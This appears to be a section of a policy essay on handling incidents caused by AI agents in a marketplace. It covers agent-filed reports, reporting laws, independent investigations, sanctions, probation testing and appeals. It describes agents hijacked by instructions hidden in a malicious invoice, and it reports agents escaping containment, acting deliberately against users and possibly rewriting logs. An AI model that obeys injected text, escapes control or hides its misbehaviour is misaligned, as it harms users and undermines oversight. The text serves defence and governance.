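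Public databases help researchers count kinds of harm but seldom explain them, because they rely mainly on news articles and voluntary submissions. For example, the OECD's entry on the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), offers an AI-generated summary of a news story. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. Somebody has to analyse the causes of single incidents and look for patterns across many.

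### Reports from agents

Agents can witness incidents that no company sees. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends malicious text to another company's agent. The sender's operator can't observe the result, and if the sender runs on its owner's computer, no intermediary monitors it. The receiving agent could report the message, but the reporting systems Chan and colleagues reviewed were designed only for people.

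A reporting tool might have helped the agents on the July message board that saw no way to alert a person. Operators should also instruct their agents to report problems.

On the marketplace, the tool could be a short form with fields for the accused agent's ID, the task number, the time, the type of harm and the message in question. Ordinary software should attach the log extract so that a hijacked agent can't rewrite it. METR makes the related argument in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026) that companies should protect the tools that record an AI system's actions as security-critical infrastructure.

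An attacker might use agents to write convincing false reports that damage a rival or distract investigators from a real incident. Chan and colleagues ask whether reporting systems might require personhood credentials in addition to identity binding.

The marketplace can filter reports in three steps:

1. Software checks that the two agents really dealt with each other and that the message matches the fingerprint the channel stored. This catches invented messages, but a match doesn't prove that the message did any harm.
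2. Software combines reports from agents with the same operator, so that 40 copies count as one witness.
3. Moderators start with reporters whose past reports held up. Under the beta score, a reporter with 12 confirmed reports out of 15 scores 0.76, and one with 1 out of 40 scores 0.05.

A low score should move a report down the queue, not delete it, since an unreliable reporter may still be right about a theft. Reports of harm in progress should go to a person as soon as the first check succeeds.

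Operators may hesitate to report their own agents because doing so hurts their reputation. Chan and colleagues mention aviation's confidential reporting systems as a way to reduce this reluctance, but they expect that holding anyone accountable will usually require government involvement. A marketplace could penalize operators less if they report themselves before anyone complains.

### Which operators the law covers

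The main AI reporting laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act separately requires reporting for systems on its high-risk list, which includes screening job applicants but not ordinary bookkeeping. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

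California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in like the Medicare one would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers of such models, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

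None of these laws would make the accounting firm report the theft of its $600. Data protection laws, however, apply whether a person or an agent caused the breach. If the agent had leaked customers' personal data in the EU, the company responsible for that data would usually have 72 hours to tell the regulator. A firm that only processed the data for a client would have to tell the client without undue delay. California and New York also require businesses to notify residents after certain breaches of personal data. For other incidents, the marketplace has to require reporting in its own rules.

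### Independent investigations

The firm can test why its agent followed instructions in an invoice, but only the developer has the training data needed to examine how the model's training made this more likely.

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 2026) proposes a way to study such causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst incidents. METR had earlier documented 44 cases at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

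The investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for training runs that had reinforced the behaviour and assess whether the developer's planned repairs would work.

Investigators would need enough access to run the models, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough studies, METR suggests removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

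The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. Some readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong didn't consider the work independent, because OpenAI controlled its terms and could decline to invite the investigators back. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but this doesn't answer the objection about independence, because OpenAI chose the firm.

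The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out the experiments METR considers most informative. A developer could keep one isolated copy so that investigators can still run them.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a US agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the agency could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, so investigations would not depend on a company's consent. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a defined trigger, stay within the limits of the incident and keep certain information confidential. Creating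 the agency would require an act of Congress, and the confidentiality rules could still keep important findings from the public.

Full investigations make sense only for serious incidents. For a $600 theft, the marketplace could pay an outside reviewer for a day to check the firm's diagnosis.

### Who bears the sanction

A sanction can apply to the instance, the configuration, the operator or everyone who uses a model version. To choose among these, the marketplace could run a test that gives the malicious invoice to copies of the agents from all 26 operators that received it, including the accounting firm.

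- **Instance:** If fresh copies of the firm's agent refuse the instruction, something in the three hijacked agents' memories probably made them vulnerable. The firm resets those three, and the other 38 keep working.
- **Configuration:** If the fresh copies obey but other operators' agents refuse, the fault probably lies in the firm's instructions or tools. All 41 agents lose the right to pay new recipients until the firm fixes it.
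- **Operator:** If the firm had turned off a filter to save money or ignored an earlier warning, it forfeits part of its stake and the incident goes on its record.
- **Model version:** Suppose ten of the 26 operators use the same model version and eight of their agents obey, but only one of the other 16 does. The marketplace then stops every agent on that version from paying new recipients until the provider or the operators find a remedy.

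The restriction on the model version also applies to the two operators whose agents refused the instruction. It is a safety measure, not a punishment, so it shouldn't lower their scores. The marketplace could exempt operators whose agents pass further tests.

More than one sanction may apply. A firm that ignored a warning about its configuration should both repair the agents and pay the penalty.

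### Readmission and probation

Before the three agents return, the firm should show that it has removed the malicious text and replaced their credentials. It should then test the exact configuration it plans to use, since a later change of model or instructions could bring the problem back.

The marketplace should test the agent with varied malicious invoices, not just the original, because the agent may refuse that wording and obey another. It needs 299 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent obeys fewer than 1% of malicious invoices. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future attacks, so the invoices should hide their instructions in many different ways. The tests should also include honest invoices, because otherwise an agent that refused every payment would pass. Some tests should be mixed into ordinary work, where the agent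 is less likely to recognise them.

The firm could then go on probation, with lower limits. The marketplace might require 30 days as well as 200 accepted jobs, because 41 agents could finish 200 jobs before any customer had checked the first. A combined limit of $500 a day on payments to new recipients would keep a day's losses from a repeat attack below what the firm's customers lost in 30 seconds. A person at the firm could approve larger payments.

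Probation that is too harsh encourages whitewashing. In the earlier example, taking a new name cost an operator about $96 in lost income. If probation cost more than that, the operator would do better to abandon the old name, and customers would lose the record of the incident. A marketplace that verifies operators can impose a longer probation, because an operator can't escape it by taking a new name.

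### When the wrong operator gets the blame

The firm might be innocent. A thief could have used its key, a rival could have arranged false reports, or the marketplace could have misread the tests. Under the sample rules, the firm gets the evidence against it and can appeal to an outside reviewer.

If the appeal succeeds, the marketplace should restore the firm's score, return its stake and send a correction to everyone who received the accusation. Customers who moved their work elsewhere may not come back. If 41 agents each earned $10 a week, a two-week suspension would cost the firm $820 even if every customer returned.

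Compensation would make the marketplace more careful about suspending people, but moderators worried about the bill might hesitate during a real attack. The marketplace could pay nothing for an emergency hold of up to a day and cover lost income after that. Some appeals should succeed only in part. For example, the firm might prove that it didn't steal the $600 but still owe a penalty for ignoring a warning about its filter.

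### People and agents compared

| Stage | Person's account | Agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Complaints may arrive in time | Software has to watch for both bursts and slow, coordinated misuse |
| Stop | Lock the account | Stop the instance, its sub-agents and, if necessary, its copies |
| Trace | Identify the account holder | Identify the operator, principal and model provider as well as the instance |
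| Undo | Staff reverse a few actions individually | Software may have to reverse thousands, with a deductible to discourage carelessness |
| Notify | Tell the account holder and the victims | Also tell the operator, and other operators whose agents received the same message |
| Report | Describe the conduct and attach messages | Add the model version, settings, tools and log |
| Filter reports | Moderators read complaints | Software first checks them against channel records and combines those from one operator |
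| Find the cause | Interview the person and check the evidence | Repeat the task with test copies; the developer may have to help |
| Sanction | Penalise the person | Repair the instance or configuration, penalise a careless operator, or restrict a model version |
| Readmit | Accept an assurance or set a waiting period | Test the exact configuration, and test it again after changes |
| Probation | Limit one account for a period | Limit all the operator's agents together, by both time and number of jobs |
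| Appeal | The person gives their side | The operator argues from logs, because the agent's own explanation is weak evidence |
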